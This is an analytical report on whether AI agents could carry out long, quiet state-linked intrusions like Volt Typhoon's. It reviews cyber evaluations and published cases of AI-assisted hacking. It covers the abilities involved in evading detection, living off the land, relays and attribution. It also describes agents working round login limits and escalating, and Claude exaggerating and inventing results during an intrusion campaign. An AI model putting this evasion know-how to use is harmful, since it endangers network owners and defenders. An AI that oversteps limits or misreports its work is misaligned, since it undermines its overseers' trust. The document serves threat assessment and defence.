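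A bad result on a neutral prompt is particularly hard to interpret because the agent may not know that an action is visible, or may know but have no reason to care, since nobody asked it to hide. Dawson and Wood examined eight transcripts in which agents succeeded at their task but were indiscreet. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote that it should be careful, but seemed to mean that it should ration its requests while it tried more ways round a limit. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 found that it could get round a limit on login attempts, and went from a small demonstration to hundreds of operations. Dawson and Wood picked these transcripts because they contained explicit reasoning, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. The reasoning a model writes may also not be the actual reason for its actions.

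Telling the agent to be discreet may not be enough. Dawson and Wood based their tasks on real security work, where they say agents made similar mistakes even after explicit instructions to avoid them.

Refusals also complicate the results. Claude Opus 5 refused the tasks, so the test provides no evidence about how stealthily it could work. When the researchers first tried GPT-5.6 Sol through an intermediary, a content filter interfered and 50 of 70 runs produced no action. They later obtained usable runs through OpenAI's programme for trusted security users. A refusal is good evidence of what an ordinary customer would get from a model, but it is almost no evidence of what someone could do with a stolen copy.

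A hacking group will tell its agent to hide, so an assessor worried about state misuse should care mostly about how well a model hides when instructed to, and about the limit of its ability. A poor score on unprompted stealth is therefore no reassurance about misuse by a group like Volt Typhoon. Unprompted stealth matters more if the worry is an agent that oversteps its instructions and conceals having done so.

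### Helping an operator and working alone

An AI system can be useful to a skilled operator long before it can run an intrusion by itself. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, tested this in a small Windows network. In two scenarios, of nine and ten steps, their agents had to obtain privileged credentials, reach a protected file and then clean up. Some agents worked alone, some first wrote their own plan and some followed an expert's plan.

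The agents with the expert's plan completed the most tasks. Failures were still frequent in all three modes, partly because agents mishandled credentials or lost track of what they had already done. Those weaknesses would be serious in a long intrusion. But an operator who supplied the plan and corrected the agent's notes could make up for some of them, so a test of the agent alone would underestimate what the two could do together.

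The first step of the nine-step scenario was to switch off the antivirus software, and a later step was to download a program that steals credentials. The scenario is a fair test of moving through a network, but even a perfect run would show very little about an AI system's ability to live off the land.

Some of the most valuable help a model could give requires no stealth. An operator could copy login records or switchgear diagrams from the victim's network and have a model study them on a computer the victim can't monitor. The model would need to read well and understand equipment such as pumps, but it wouldn't need to predict alerts. An agent working alone would need all ten abilities, or ordinary software in place of some of them, because nobody would be there to correct its notes or stop it.

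Partial help from an AI agent could also matter more than its share of the work suggests. If staff time limits how many victims' networks a group can maintain access to, an agent that halves the time spent on each would let the same team handle twice as many.

Researchers have mostly built offensive AI systems that act without human approval. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covered 47 such systems and found that only eight kept a human approval step. It also found that the stages of an attack that require stealth or long-term awareness received little attention. Autonomy has therefore advanced furthest in the stages that need the least patience, which makes it hard to extrapolate from these systems to an intrusion that lasts several years.

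### Which abilities are distinctive

A ransomware crew that spends two weeks in a network has to do much of what Volt Typhoon does. It studies the victim, finds a way in, hides where its traffic comes from and tries not to set off alarms before it is ready. An AI system that could do all this would be dangerous, but not necessarily suited to pre-positioning.

The crew can be much worse at fitting in with one network, keeping access through change, holding accurate notes over months and choosing to do nothing. Most of its passwords won't expire in two weeks, and it is going to announce itself anyway. These four abilities are the distinctive part of the profile, and they are harder to buy than a relay or an exploit because they depend on continuing attention to one victim.

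Any intruder benefits from estimating how visible it is and managing its traces, but these abilities matter more for long pre-positioning. A criminal crew caught after three weeks may already have its money, whereas an operator waiting for a war would lose its access before using it. Relays also differ in degree. Volt Typhoon's are unusually good, but any intruder benefits from hiding its address and can get relays from suppliers.

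Attackers need knowledge of operational technology (OT) when they want to cause a particular physical effect at a particular time. They can do without it for patient spying, or if they are content to disrupt whatever they find exposed.

The four distinctive abilities distinguish long intrusions from short ones, whether the goal is sabotage or espionage. A spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for five years needs them as much as a saboteur does. An AI system that had all four would therefore raise concerns well beyond the sabotage of water and power systems.

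### Published taxonomies

ATT&CK, the catalogue of intruder behaviour, covers most of the ten abilities in some form. But it classifies what intruders do, so it has no natural place for a decision not to act. It also classifies a stolen login the same way whether it was used at a plausible or implausible hour, so it misses the difference that environment-specific tradecraft makes.

Rodriguez and colleagues' framework for Google DeepMind groups skills into operational security, exploiting vulnerabilities, developing malware and gathering information. It divides operational security into evading discovery, evading attribution and adapting. Evading discovery corresponds roughly to estimating visibility, and evading attribution to relays and traces. Adapting is the closest to fitting in, though an agent can get past an obstacle without knowing what is normal in the network. Malware development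 has its own group, although Volt Typhoon needs little malware inside most networks. Long-term notes, upkeep and OT knowledge have no group of their own.

Dawson and Wood use six headings for stealth:

- handling credentials without leaking them;
- avoiding destructive changes;
- not setting off defensive systems;
- not sending identifying information to the target;
- keeping working notes out of finished reports;
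- avoiding unnecessary activity.

Of all the headings in these taxonomies, the last comes closest to describing a choice to do nothing. But the tasks came from authorised security testing, and some of the headings describe a considerate tester more than a hidden one. For example, one task marked agents down for using real people's accounts instead of creating a test account. At a small utility, a new account might attract more attention than an existing one.

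*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* goes further towards covering long stays by treating durable control as a separate class from gaining access. It defines durable control as the ability to keep operating, move a foothold and coordinate activity without continuous human direction, and finds less research on it than on any of its other four classes. But this class concerns agents that must keep themselves running somewhere, while Volt Typhoon's foothold is often just a password, which stays usable without the intruders running anything.

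These taxonomies describe hiding much better than they describe waiting, since most of them draw on records of what intruders or AI agents did, and waiting produces few actions to record.

### Would a strong general agent make the list unnecessary?

One could object that dividing up these abilities is wasted effort because a good enough general agent will have them all. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, lends this some support. It comments on an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, that was run largely by AI, and concludes that a general-purpose model with ordinary security tools could do much of the work of an advanced intrusion team.

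The objection probably holds for much of the list. Studying an organisation, keeping notes and reading engineering documents are close to ordinary office work, and progress in general agents should improve all three together. A general agent can also read the public advisories on Volt Typhoon to learn what the group did.

Dawson and Wood found, by contrast, that solving tasks and solving them discreetly were largely independent, and that the two models that solved the smallest shares of their tasks had the most discreet successes. Differences between the tasks weaken this evidence, because weaker models may have looked careful only because nearly all the tasks they could solve were ones where the obvious solution was also the discreet one. The results within single tasks are more convincing. In one task, agents reached the goal in 70% of runs, and the judges considered none of those successes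 discreet. Competence alone clearly didn't produce discretion there, at least when nobody had asked the agents to be discreet.

A better reason to expect some abilities to lag is that an agent may get little feedback on whether it has been detected. An agent learns to write software partly because a program that doesn't work fails at once, but an intruder may get no sign that defenders have noticed it. At Littleton, officials watched the intruders for about a month before evicting them, and the intruders' access presumably seemed to work normally throughout. An agent trained on whether its actions succeed would wrongly learn from such a month that it had been quiet enough. Developers could correct this in a simulated network by showing the agent the alerts it triggered, but the value of that training would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

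The need for local knowledge also limits what an agent can do through general ability alone. Even a very capable agent can't deduce which administrator works on Sundays. It has to look, which carries some risk. A stronger agent would presumably need to look less, so the limit may shrink without disappearing.

The dispute is empirical. If scores on all ten abilities rose together from one model to the next, assessors could test two or three and infer the rest. If a model's restraint and its judgement of how visible its actions are lagged behind, an overall score would exaggerate how long it could stay hidden on its own. The score could also understate the danger of giving the model to an experienced operator, who can supply the restraint and judgement.

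## What do current AI cyber tests measure, and how have models done?

Most published tests measure whether an AI model can find flaws in software, turn them into exploits and move through a small, undefended network. As of late 2026, the strongest models do very well at all three. Tests of whether a model can avoid detection are rarer, and models score lower on them. In a comparison of two recent OpenAI models, the newer one was barely better at evasion than the older one.

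A cyber range is a simulated network in which testers study attackers, human or AI. A defended range also has working detection tools, or people or AI agents that respond to the attacker. The main kinds of test differ in what the agent starts with and in what happens when it does something detectable.

| Kind of test | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Who or what defends | Does being noticed cost anything? |
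|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated challenge | One program or machine, often with a known flaw | A working exploit or a hidden code | Usually only the program's own protections | No |
| Multi-step range | A foothold in a small company's network, and a goal | Reaching the goal, such as protected data | Sometimes antivirus; nobody responds | No |
| OT range | A foothold in a simulated industrial site | Reaching a set end state, such as disrupted equipment | Nobody responds | No |
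| Defended range | An entry point and a goal | Machines or accounts taken over | Detection tools and an active defender | Yes, the defender may lock the agent out |
| Evasion test | Usually a short task | Doing the task without being noticed, or discreetly | Detection tools or judges | Yes, it lowers the score |

### Isolated challenges

In the traditional exercise, called capture the flag, the agent has to break into a program or machine to find a hidden code. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was moving on from these exercises because they were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. MITRE's OCCULT, a test framework from the same period, relied partly on multiple-choice questions about offensive operations, which a model can answer correctly without being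 able to run an operation.

Labs now test whether models can exploit real flaws. Anthropic describes one such test in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The model gets 50 kinds of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser and has to turn one of them into an exploit that copies a secret. Some of the browser's usual protections are missing. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 of 250 trials, Opus 5 in 131 and Mythos 5 in 221. Anthropic reports 245 in its later card for Mythos 5.1, so the test has almost no room left to show improvement.

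The latest model in that series came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off.

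OpenAI (2026) says GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which collects the company's figures, reports that the model scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark but 39% on a version dated June to August 2026. The newer tasks may be harder, or the model's training data may have included some of the older flaws. Either way, 39% is probably the better guide to how the model would do against a flaw that has just become public.

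GPT-6 Astra's reverse-engineering score matters more for edge devices such as routers and firewalls. Their manufacturers rarely publish source code, so anyone looking for flaws has to work out what the finished program does. The model solved 88% of the test's tasks at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some targets are still difficult. Anthropic also asks its models to find flaws in fully patched open-source software, starting from about 830 entry points and with no clues about the target. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw that at least crashed the program in 78.7% of trials, but it gained full control of the program's flow on only 17 targets. Mythos 5 did so on 13 and Opus 5 on four. The models are about equally good at finding flaws and differ mainly in how well they can exploit them.

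AISI converts a model's results on short tasks into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. This raised the implied annual growth from less than threefold to nearly sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the two models scored close to 100%, and The Decoder points out that this makes their actual time horizons very uncertain.

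None of these scores depends on stealth. A model that is good at developing exploits could give Volt Typhoon another zero-day, but the operators would still have to stay hidden after using it.

### Multi-step ranges

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. The agent starts inside the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do so, it must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer a program.

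The agent works with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools installed. The agent isn't penalized for using them, so the range tests whether it can attack a network, but not whether it can do so by living off the land.

Each attempt has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At Mythos 5.2's list prices, that many tokens would cost $800 to $4,000, depending on the mix of reading and writing, so a state could afford thousands of attempts. AISI thinks higher token limits would probably improve the results.

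The table shows AISI's results for three Anthropic models. The success rates for Mythos Preview date from May 2026 and come from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rest come from Anthropic's system card, which reproduces AISI's findings on an early version of Opus 5.

| Range | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Similar to the other two | Solved in 8 of 10 attempts |
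| Doing Life (company network with basic defences) | Unsolved; reached step 21 of 23 | Unsolved; reached step 21 of 23 | Unsolved; reached step 22 of 23 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial site) | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Unsolved | Unsolved; best attempts got 3 of 5 flags |

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank models this close together. Eight successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%, and six out of ten with one from about 31% to 83%. AISI says only that the three models performed similarly on its cyber tests. Samples this small are normal in such tests. In another exercise, AISI ran seven models on two ranges 122 times in total, or about nine runs per model on each range.

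According to the research group Epoch AI, testers used two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, while the one Anthropic gave to outside partners in April was much stronger. Some of the public disagreement about the model's capabilities came from people describing different versions.

Doing Life runs antivirus software on every machine, disables older and weaker protocols, and requires cryptographic signatures on network traffic. These defenses may have stopped the models just short of the end, though Opus 5 still completed 22 of the 23 steps in its best attempt. That attempt overstates its overall performance, because Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models and cleared the later stages less consistently.

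AISI concludes that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access. It cautions that its test networks are small and contain deliberately planted weaknesses, that the agent doesn't have to choose a target or find a first way in, and that nobody acts on the detections the range records.

Models that anyone can download are close behind. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on the ranges as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, and put the overall lag at four to seven months. A state group can run such a model on its own computers, without a lab's safeguards or monitoring.

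### Industrial ranges

Cooling Tower is AISI's range for industrial control systems. According to The Decoder, when AISI first tested Mythos Preview on it, the model stalled in the IT network and never reached the industrial part. That failure therefore provided no evidence about how well the model understands operational technology. The later version's three successes are better evidence, because that version had to get through the whole range.

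At the time of the Opus 5 card, Mythos Preview was the only model to have solved Cooling Tower, and its successor, Mythos 5, had not. The newer model may have been worse at this range, or the difference may be partly luck, since a model would fail five attempts in a row about 17% of the time if its true success rate were 30%. AISI draws no strong conclusion about what Opus 5 could do against OT.

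Even a perfect score on this range would not show that an agent could run a campaign like Volt Typhoon's. The range tests whether an agent, acting as soon as it can, reaches an end state in one simulated plant. The operators at Littleton were collecting documents about a particular utility, and anyone preparing for a war would need to time the effect for a particular day, perhaps years later.

### Tests with defenders, and tests of evasion

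CyScenarioBench, which Irregular built, is one of the more realistic tests in the labs' system cards. Its scenarios are based on real incidents and include monitoring that responds to the attacker and simulated employees with varying levels of security awareness. On a subset of nine challenges, Anthropic reports average solve rates of 47.0% for Mythos 5, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 24.4% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 both scored considerably higher on the Firefox test. The gap may be due to the monitoring or to the harder planning, but the solve rate alone doesn't show whether an agent failed because it was detected or because it lost track of the task.

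Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scores evasion separately. It compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks that each test one kind of skill.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

This is the best evidence so far on whether general progress also improves stealth. Over one model generation, the scores for attacking reached the ceiling while the score for evasion hardly changed. This is consistent with models getting little feedback on whether anyone has noticed them, but two models from one company can't establish the cause. The 52% average on short tasks also isn't the chance of staying hidden in a real network, where an agent would have to avoid notice many times in a row.

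Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, and said that using the model offensively could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

Dawson and Wood's StealthBench grades how discreetly agents act when they haven't been told to hide. The two tests therefore measure different things, and it would be a mistake to average their scores or treat either as a general measure of stealth.

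AISI says it plans tests with active monitoring, endpoint detection and people responding in real time. It has also run several models against a staging copy of its own systems, which it says has exactly the same detection systems and defences as the live version. Every model found weaknesses worth patching, but an agent can find a weakness without being able to exploit it unnoticed.

### "Synthetic APTs"

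*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed published experiment with active defenders. An APT (advanced persistent threat) is the security industry's term for a skilled group that keeps coming back, usually on behalf of a state. The researchers wanted to know whether AI agents could imitate particular groups well enough to confuse investigators.

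They chose five groups: Russia's APT28, APT29 and Sandworm, China's APT41, and North Korea's Lazarus Group. For each group, they wrote instructions covering its usual aims and methods, based on its ATT&CK page. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics, the company that led the study.

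Each imitation ran once against each defender on each of two ranges, for a total of 20 runs. One range was a company network of about 20 machines. The other, which the researchers call military, joined a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines behind stricter internal barriers. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

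The researchers count all ten runs on the company network as wins for the attacker, and all ten on the military network as successful defences or stalemates. However, in one company run the agent held only two firewalls, which falls short of the study's own threshold of three machines or control of the whole domain. On the military network, one agent took over two machines after the defender's session had ended. Results still differed much more between the networks than between the imitated groups.

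The choice of defender mattered, but less than the network. On the company network, the attacker compromised an average of 4.6 machines against Opus 4.6 and 9.8 against alias2-mini. The most effective defence was to change the preset passwords on security tools before the attacker arrived. Some defenders weakened their own defences, for example by locking themselves out or leaving a readable password on a machine they were protecting.

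The agents were noisy. In the 13 runs with a recorded detection time, the median was about 30 minutes, and scanning or password guessing usually triggered the detection. The study's text lists three further runs in which the defender never noticed the attacker, but its table of detection times has four. In one of these undetected runs, the agent guessed passwords more than 80,000 times, so it went unnoticed because of the defender's failings rather than its own skill.

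Some of the agents lived off the land by the definition used for Volt Typhoon. Balassone and colleagues say that none did, even though several of the imitated groups are known for it. In eight of the ten company runs, the agents took over software that the defenders used to manage machines and worked through it, although nothing in their instructions suggested this. Human operators did something similar when they used Silent Train to go after management platforms, so this is probably the closest of these results to Volt Typhoon's recent methods.

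Detection did not reliably stop the attacker. The fastest detection took eight minutes, and the attacker in that run still took over 12 machines afterward. That might be enough for a ransomware crew, but an operator who needs access to last for years would have failed once it was detected.

### What this means for attribution

All 20 agents, each imitating a hacking group, began their intrusions with the same scanning and password guessing, presumably because they were the same model with the same tools. They differed only later, and only on the company network, where 55% to 80% of the techniques each agent used also appeared in the ATT&CK profile of the group it was copying.

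The study interprets this differently in its summary and its discussion. The summary says the imitations were good enough for investigators to mistake them for the real groups. The discussion, however, says the agents' traces bore little resemblance to the assigned profiles, and that attribution fails because the imitation is "too generic".

A high match with one state group's profile is not enough for an agent imitating that group to fool a careful analyst, because state groups share many techniques with one another and with criminals. Suppose an agent uses 40 techniques, and 30 of them (75%) appear in the profile of the group it is imitating. If 28 of the same 40 (70%) also appear in another group's profile, an investigator learns very little about which group is responsible.

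The threat to attribution is therefore narrower than the study's subtitle, "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution" (TTP stands for tactics, techniques and procedures), suggests. A list of techniques was already weak evidence of who was responsible, and AI agents will make it weaker. But the case against Volt Typhoon depends heavily on which victims the intruders choose and what they do with their access. A convincing imitator would have to break into water utilities and then do very little for years, which takes far more time and effort than writing a prompt.

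AI could still make it harder to identify the attacker in the first days after a discovery, when investigators may have only a few traces and governments want to know who is responsible. If several groups use the same model, those traces may reflect the model's usual methods more than its operator's. QTFY's shared relays created a similar problem, because the evidence led to a supplier with several customers.

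The experiment used one attacking model and mostly one set of supporting software. A preliminary check with different software and a different test network reproduced recognisable traces for two of the five groups. A newer model instructed to produce a false trail might do much better.

### How the tests cover the abilities

The table shows how well these tests cover the ordinary work of an intrusion, in the first row, and then the ten abilities that a long, quiet operation seems to need. "Tested" means at least one test measures most of the ability under reasonable conditions.

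| Ability | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials and moving between machines | Tested | The Last Ones and similar ranges |
| Learning an organisation from outside | Partly tested | Short information-gathering tasks; AISI's ranges supply the target |
| Running and retiring relays | Untested | The ranges have no relay network to manage |
| Entry through edge devices | Partly tested | Exploit tests, mostly on browsers and other ordinary software |
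| Fitting in with one network | Untested | CyScenarioBench simulates employees but gives no separate score for fitting in |
| Estimating visibility | Untested | None of the tests asks agents to predict alerts |
| Managing traces and attribution | Partly tested | Irregular's evasion tasks, StealthBench and "Synthetic APTs" |
| Keeping access through change | Untested | Some defenders changed passwords, but over hours instead of years |
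| Holding a plan and accurate notes | Partly tested | Long ranges, in which the agent works from summaries of its earlier steps |
| OT knowledge | Partly tested | Cooling Tower |
| Choosing to do nothing | Partly tested | StealthBench marks down unnecessary activity but doesn't reward waiting |

Some of these labels are debatable. An agent that works through 100 million tokens has to condense its own history repeatedly, which tests how well it keeps notes. But the simulated network doesn't change unless the agent changes it, so the notes don't otherwise go out of date. Of the four abilities that most distinguish long intrusions from short ones, current tests cover two only partly and the other two not at all.

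### What a high score on an undefended range shows

A model that solves The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts can carry out a long chain of dependent steps without help. If it had only one try at each of the 32 steps, and failures were independent, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.3% of the time to finish that often. In practice it can make many mistakes and recover from them, which is also an important skill for an intruder.

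But on an undefended range, the only consequence of a mistake is that the agent uses more tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each try at a step works half the time and that the agent may try each of the 32 steps up to ten times. It would reach the end in about 97% of runs, with about 32 failed tries per run. Now suppose each failed try has a 5% chance of alerting someone who ends the intrusion. The same agent would reach the end in only about 21% of runs. A better score on the undefended range could come from making fewer mistakes, which would also help in a defended network, or from retrying more, which could make the agent more likely to be caught there.

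How much this matters depends on the victim. At a utility where nobody reads the alerts, the 5% in the example is close to zero, and an undefended range is a fairly realistic model of the network. Several of Volt Typhoon's known victims were small organisations with little security, and even a large federal agency failed to notice CISA's red team for five months. AISI's results are more worrying for targets like these than the phrase "no active defenders" might suggest, but they are much weaker evidence about a big electricity company with its own security staff.

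The scores can also understate the danger, because an operator preparing for a future crisis may not need to complete the range. Opus 5 failed Doing Life at the last of its 23 steps. An operator who wanted only working administrator credentials and a way back in might have had both well before that step, and would then have had good reason to stop.

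## How have state-linked operators used AI in intrusions so far?

State-linked operators have used AI mainly to attack more organisations in less time. Nobody has publicly documented a group using it to maintain covert access to a network for years, although some AI-assisted break-ins gave intruders access they could keep using. Between 2024 and late 2026, AI's role grew from answering questions to carrying out most of a break-in.

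### From advice to action

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), an early public account prepared with OpenAI, covered five groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups mostly used chatbots for research, translation and help with scripts, and the companies had found no significant attack that relied on chatbots. Microsoft identified activity on infrastructure that it already associated with hackers and passed the details to OpenAI. This method can't find a group whose infrastructure Microsoft doesn't know.

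In July 2025 Ukraine's national incident-response team, CERT-UA, described a program called LameHug, which it attributed with moderate confidence to Russia's APT28. When run, the program sent prompts to an online language model, which returned commands for gathering information and documents from the victim's computer. People had written the prompts in advance and sent the phishing emails. An ordinary script could have done the same job, so LameHug was closer to an experiment than a new ability.

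Anthropic reported a more substantial case in August 2025. During a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure, a Chinese actor had used its Claude models for 12 of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then listed. The operators used Claude to write code, give technical advice and analyse what they found, but ran the intrusions themselves. The apparent victims included large telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems.

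Anthropic knew about the campaign because the operators were using its service. A provider can read the requests but usually can't examine the victims' machines, so it has better evidence of what the AI did than of what the hackers achieved. The campaign lasted nine months, but that isn't evidence that anyone stayed in one network that long. The AI seems to have been a general assistant, useful for both fast and patient work.

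### The automated campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic had noticed the activity on its own platform in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating it.

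People chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. Claude then explored networks, tested for flaws, collected credentials and sorted stolen data, mostly through ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people made four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from exploration to exploitation and what data to take.

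Security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, which left outsiders unable to look for the campaign or check Anthropic's account. He also thought existing defences would probably detect the campaign's open-source tools. Other researchers doubted that the AI had added much to the automation hackers already had.

Anthropic answered the last point by saying that the novelty was in coordinating common tools, so the lack of new ones was part of the finding. It also said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, which doesn't help outsiders check its account. Anthropic reported that Claude had exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, including credentials that didn't work. The company also corrected its announcement, which had first said thousands of requests per second instead of thousands in total,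 often several per second.

The 80% to 90% figure is a better measure of how much manual work the operators avoided than of how much skill they could do without. If an agent takes 1,000 small actions and a person makes six decisions, the agent has taken over 99% of the actions, but the six decisions may determine whether the operation succeeds.

Other companies and governments have since described similar attacks, which makes Anthropic's basic account much more believable. Beaumont's point about detection has held up fairly well, since the later tools are noisy too.

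Anthropic found that Claude had kept detailed records throughout the operation. The company also saw evidence that the hackers had afterwards passed lasting access to other teams, which is the most interesting detail for pre-positioning. If they did, AI handled the fast part of the intrusion and people took over the long-term access, much as SYLVANITE breaks in and hands its access to Volt Typhoon.

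### What the providers saw next

OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that hackers were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. In February 2026, Google reported that APT31, a Chinese state-linked group, had used Gemini to plan tests of specific American targets and had tried HexStrike, a tool that connects language models to hacking software.

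Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) likewise describes AI as speeding up work while people keep control of objectives, targets and deployment. Microsoft had seen early experiments with agents that make successive decisions and carry out tasks, but had not yet seen such agents used at scale.

The same account includes the best-documented use of AI to keep access to an organization. North Koreans get remote IT jobs under false identities, and Microsoft found that AI helped them fabricate those identities, deceive people and sustain the scheme for a long time at low cost. Their employers give them logins, so they don't need to steal any.

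This is an almost pure case of living off valid credentials. But the AI mostly helps a person pass as an ordinary employee, and the operations Microsoft described were probably meant to earn money. Helping software go unnoticed in a water company's network is a fairly different task, although a model that can write a convincing message to a colleague could be useful there too.

### ARTEX

By autumn 2026, the use of AI agents in intrusions had moved past the experimental stage. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) uses "agentic offensive framework" for software in which language-model agents automate stages of an attack. The alert names five, including HexStrike, Cairn and ARTEX.

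A Chinese developer released the AI penetration testing tool ARTEX in July 2026, saying it was for authorised testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and its agents turn that into commands and run them. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so users connect it to one. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), hackers had adopted it by August. The FBI found that attackers' installations most often used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are fairly cheap and capable and showed no safeguards against this kind of use.

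The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies were already circulating and it continued to spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of news coverage, reports 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet by late November. About 90% first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the ARTEX framework, including Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon and Storm-0940. The groups used it to speed up work they were already doing, such as exploring networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications.

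The clearest example is a campaign by Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese government. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that the group broke into ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, and tried to compromise hundreds of other organisations. Most attempts failed, but the group gained lasting privileged access to cloud systems at many victims, in several cases within three hours of first targeting them.

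The number of victims reached through ConnectWise is uncertain. According to the FBI's notice of 13 November, the break-in "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of ConnectWise's customers' cloud accounts. According to the text that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted six days later, the hackers only attempted to sign in to those accounts. The second version is safer to rely on, and it fits Microsoft's finding that most of the targeting failed.

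Three hours is fast, but the human operators in Secureworks' 2021 case needed only 90 minutes to get the account database. However, Secureworks' timing starts after the break-in, while Microsoft's starts before it. ARTEX probably helps more by letting one operator attack many organisations at once than by making any single attack quicker. CISA similarly found that the frameworks leave hackers' methods unchanged but increase the number of organisations they attack and the variety of routes they try.

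### Speed at the expense of stealth

ARTEX is not stealthy by default. Greig's *Microsoft* (2026), an article for The Record on the company's findings, explains that the framework sends many kinds of request in a short time and retries or moves on at machine speed. Operators can change the address their traffic comes from, but the burst of requests still reveals them, so CISA tells defenders to watch for bursts of activity and for disabled security tools.

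In 2024, Microsoft reported that Storm-0940 was using passwords guessed through a network of hijacked routers. In about 80% of cases, the network tried only one login per account per day, which is slow enough to escape most alerts. Two years later, the group chose a noisier tool, presumably because reaching so many victims was worth the added risk of detection.

Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive cyber company Twenty, said that operators who move this fast are "trading off on stealth" and on depth, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). But *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Amazon executives think attackers can move quickly and still blend in, even when the tools leave recognisable traces. Both views could be right about different stages of an intrusion.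 A burst of failed exploits is easy to see, but if one attempt produces a working login, the operator can stop the agents and return a month later looking like an employee.

Nobody can yet know whether access gained this way lasts. In Microsoft's account of Storm-0940, "persistence" means that the group had set up a way to return, and the campaign had begun only in September. By early December the oldest possible ARTEX intrusion was about five months old, so no public report could yet describe one that went undetected for several years. Brickstorm intrusions, by comparison, lasted 393 days on average.

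Cairn, another framework, may be more useful against well-defended targets. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) relays Amazon's finding that Chinese hackers allegedly used it to discover a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia. Google saw it used in intrusions at American aerospace companies. A group like Volt Typhoon already has fast scanning, so a supply of newly discovered flaws would help it more.

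### The breaches of US federal agencies

In its alert at the start of December 2026, CISA confirmed that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA didn't name the victims or culprits, and a spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI against government and law enforcement organisations, among others, since at least October. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI didn't name anyone either.

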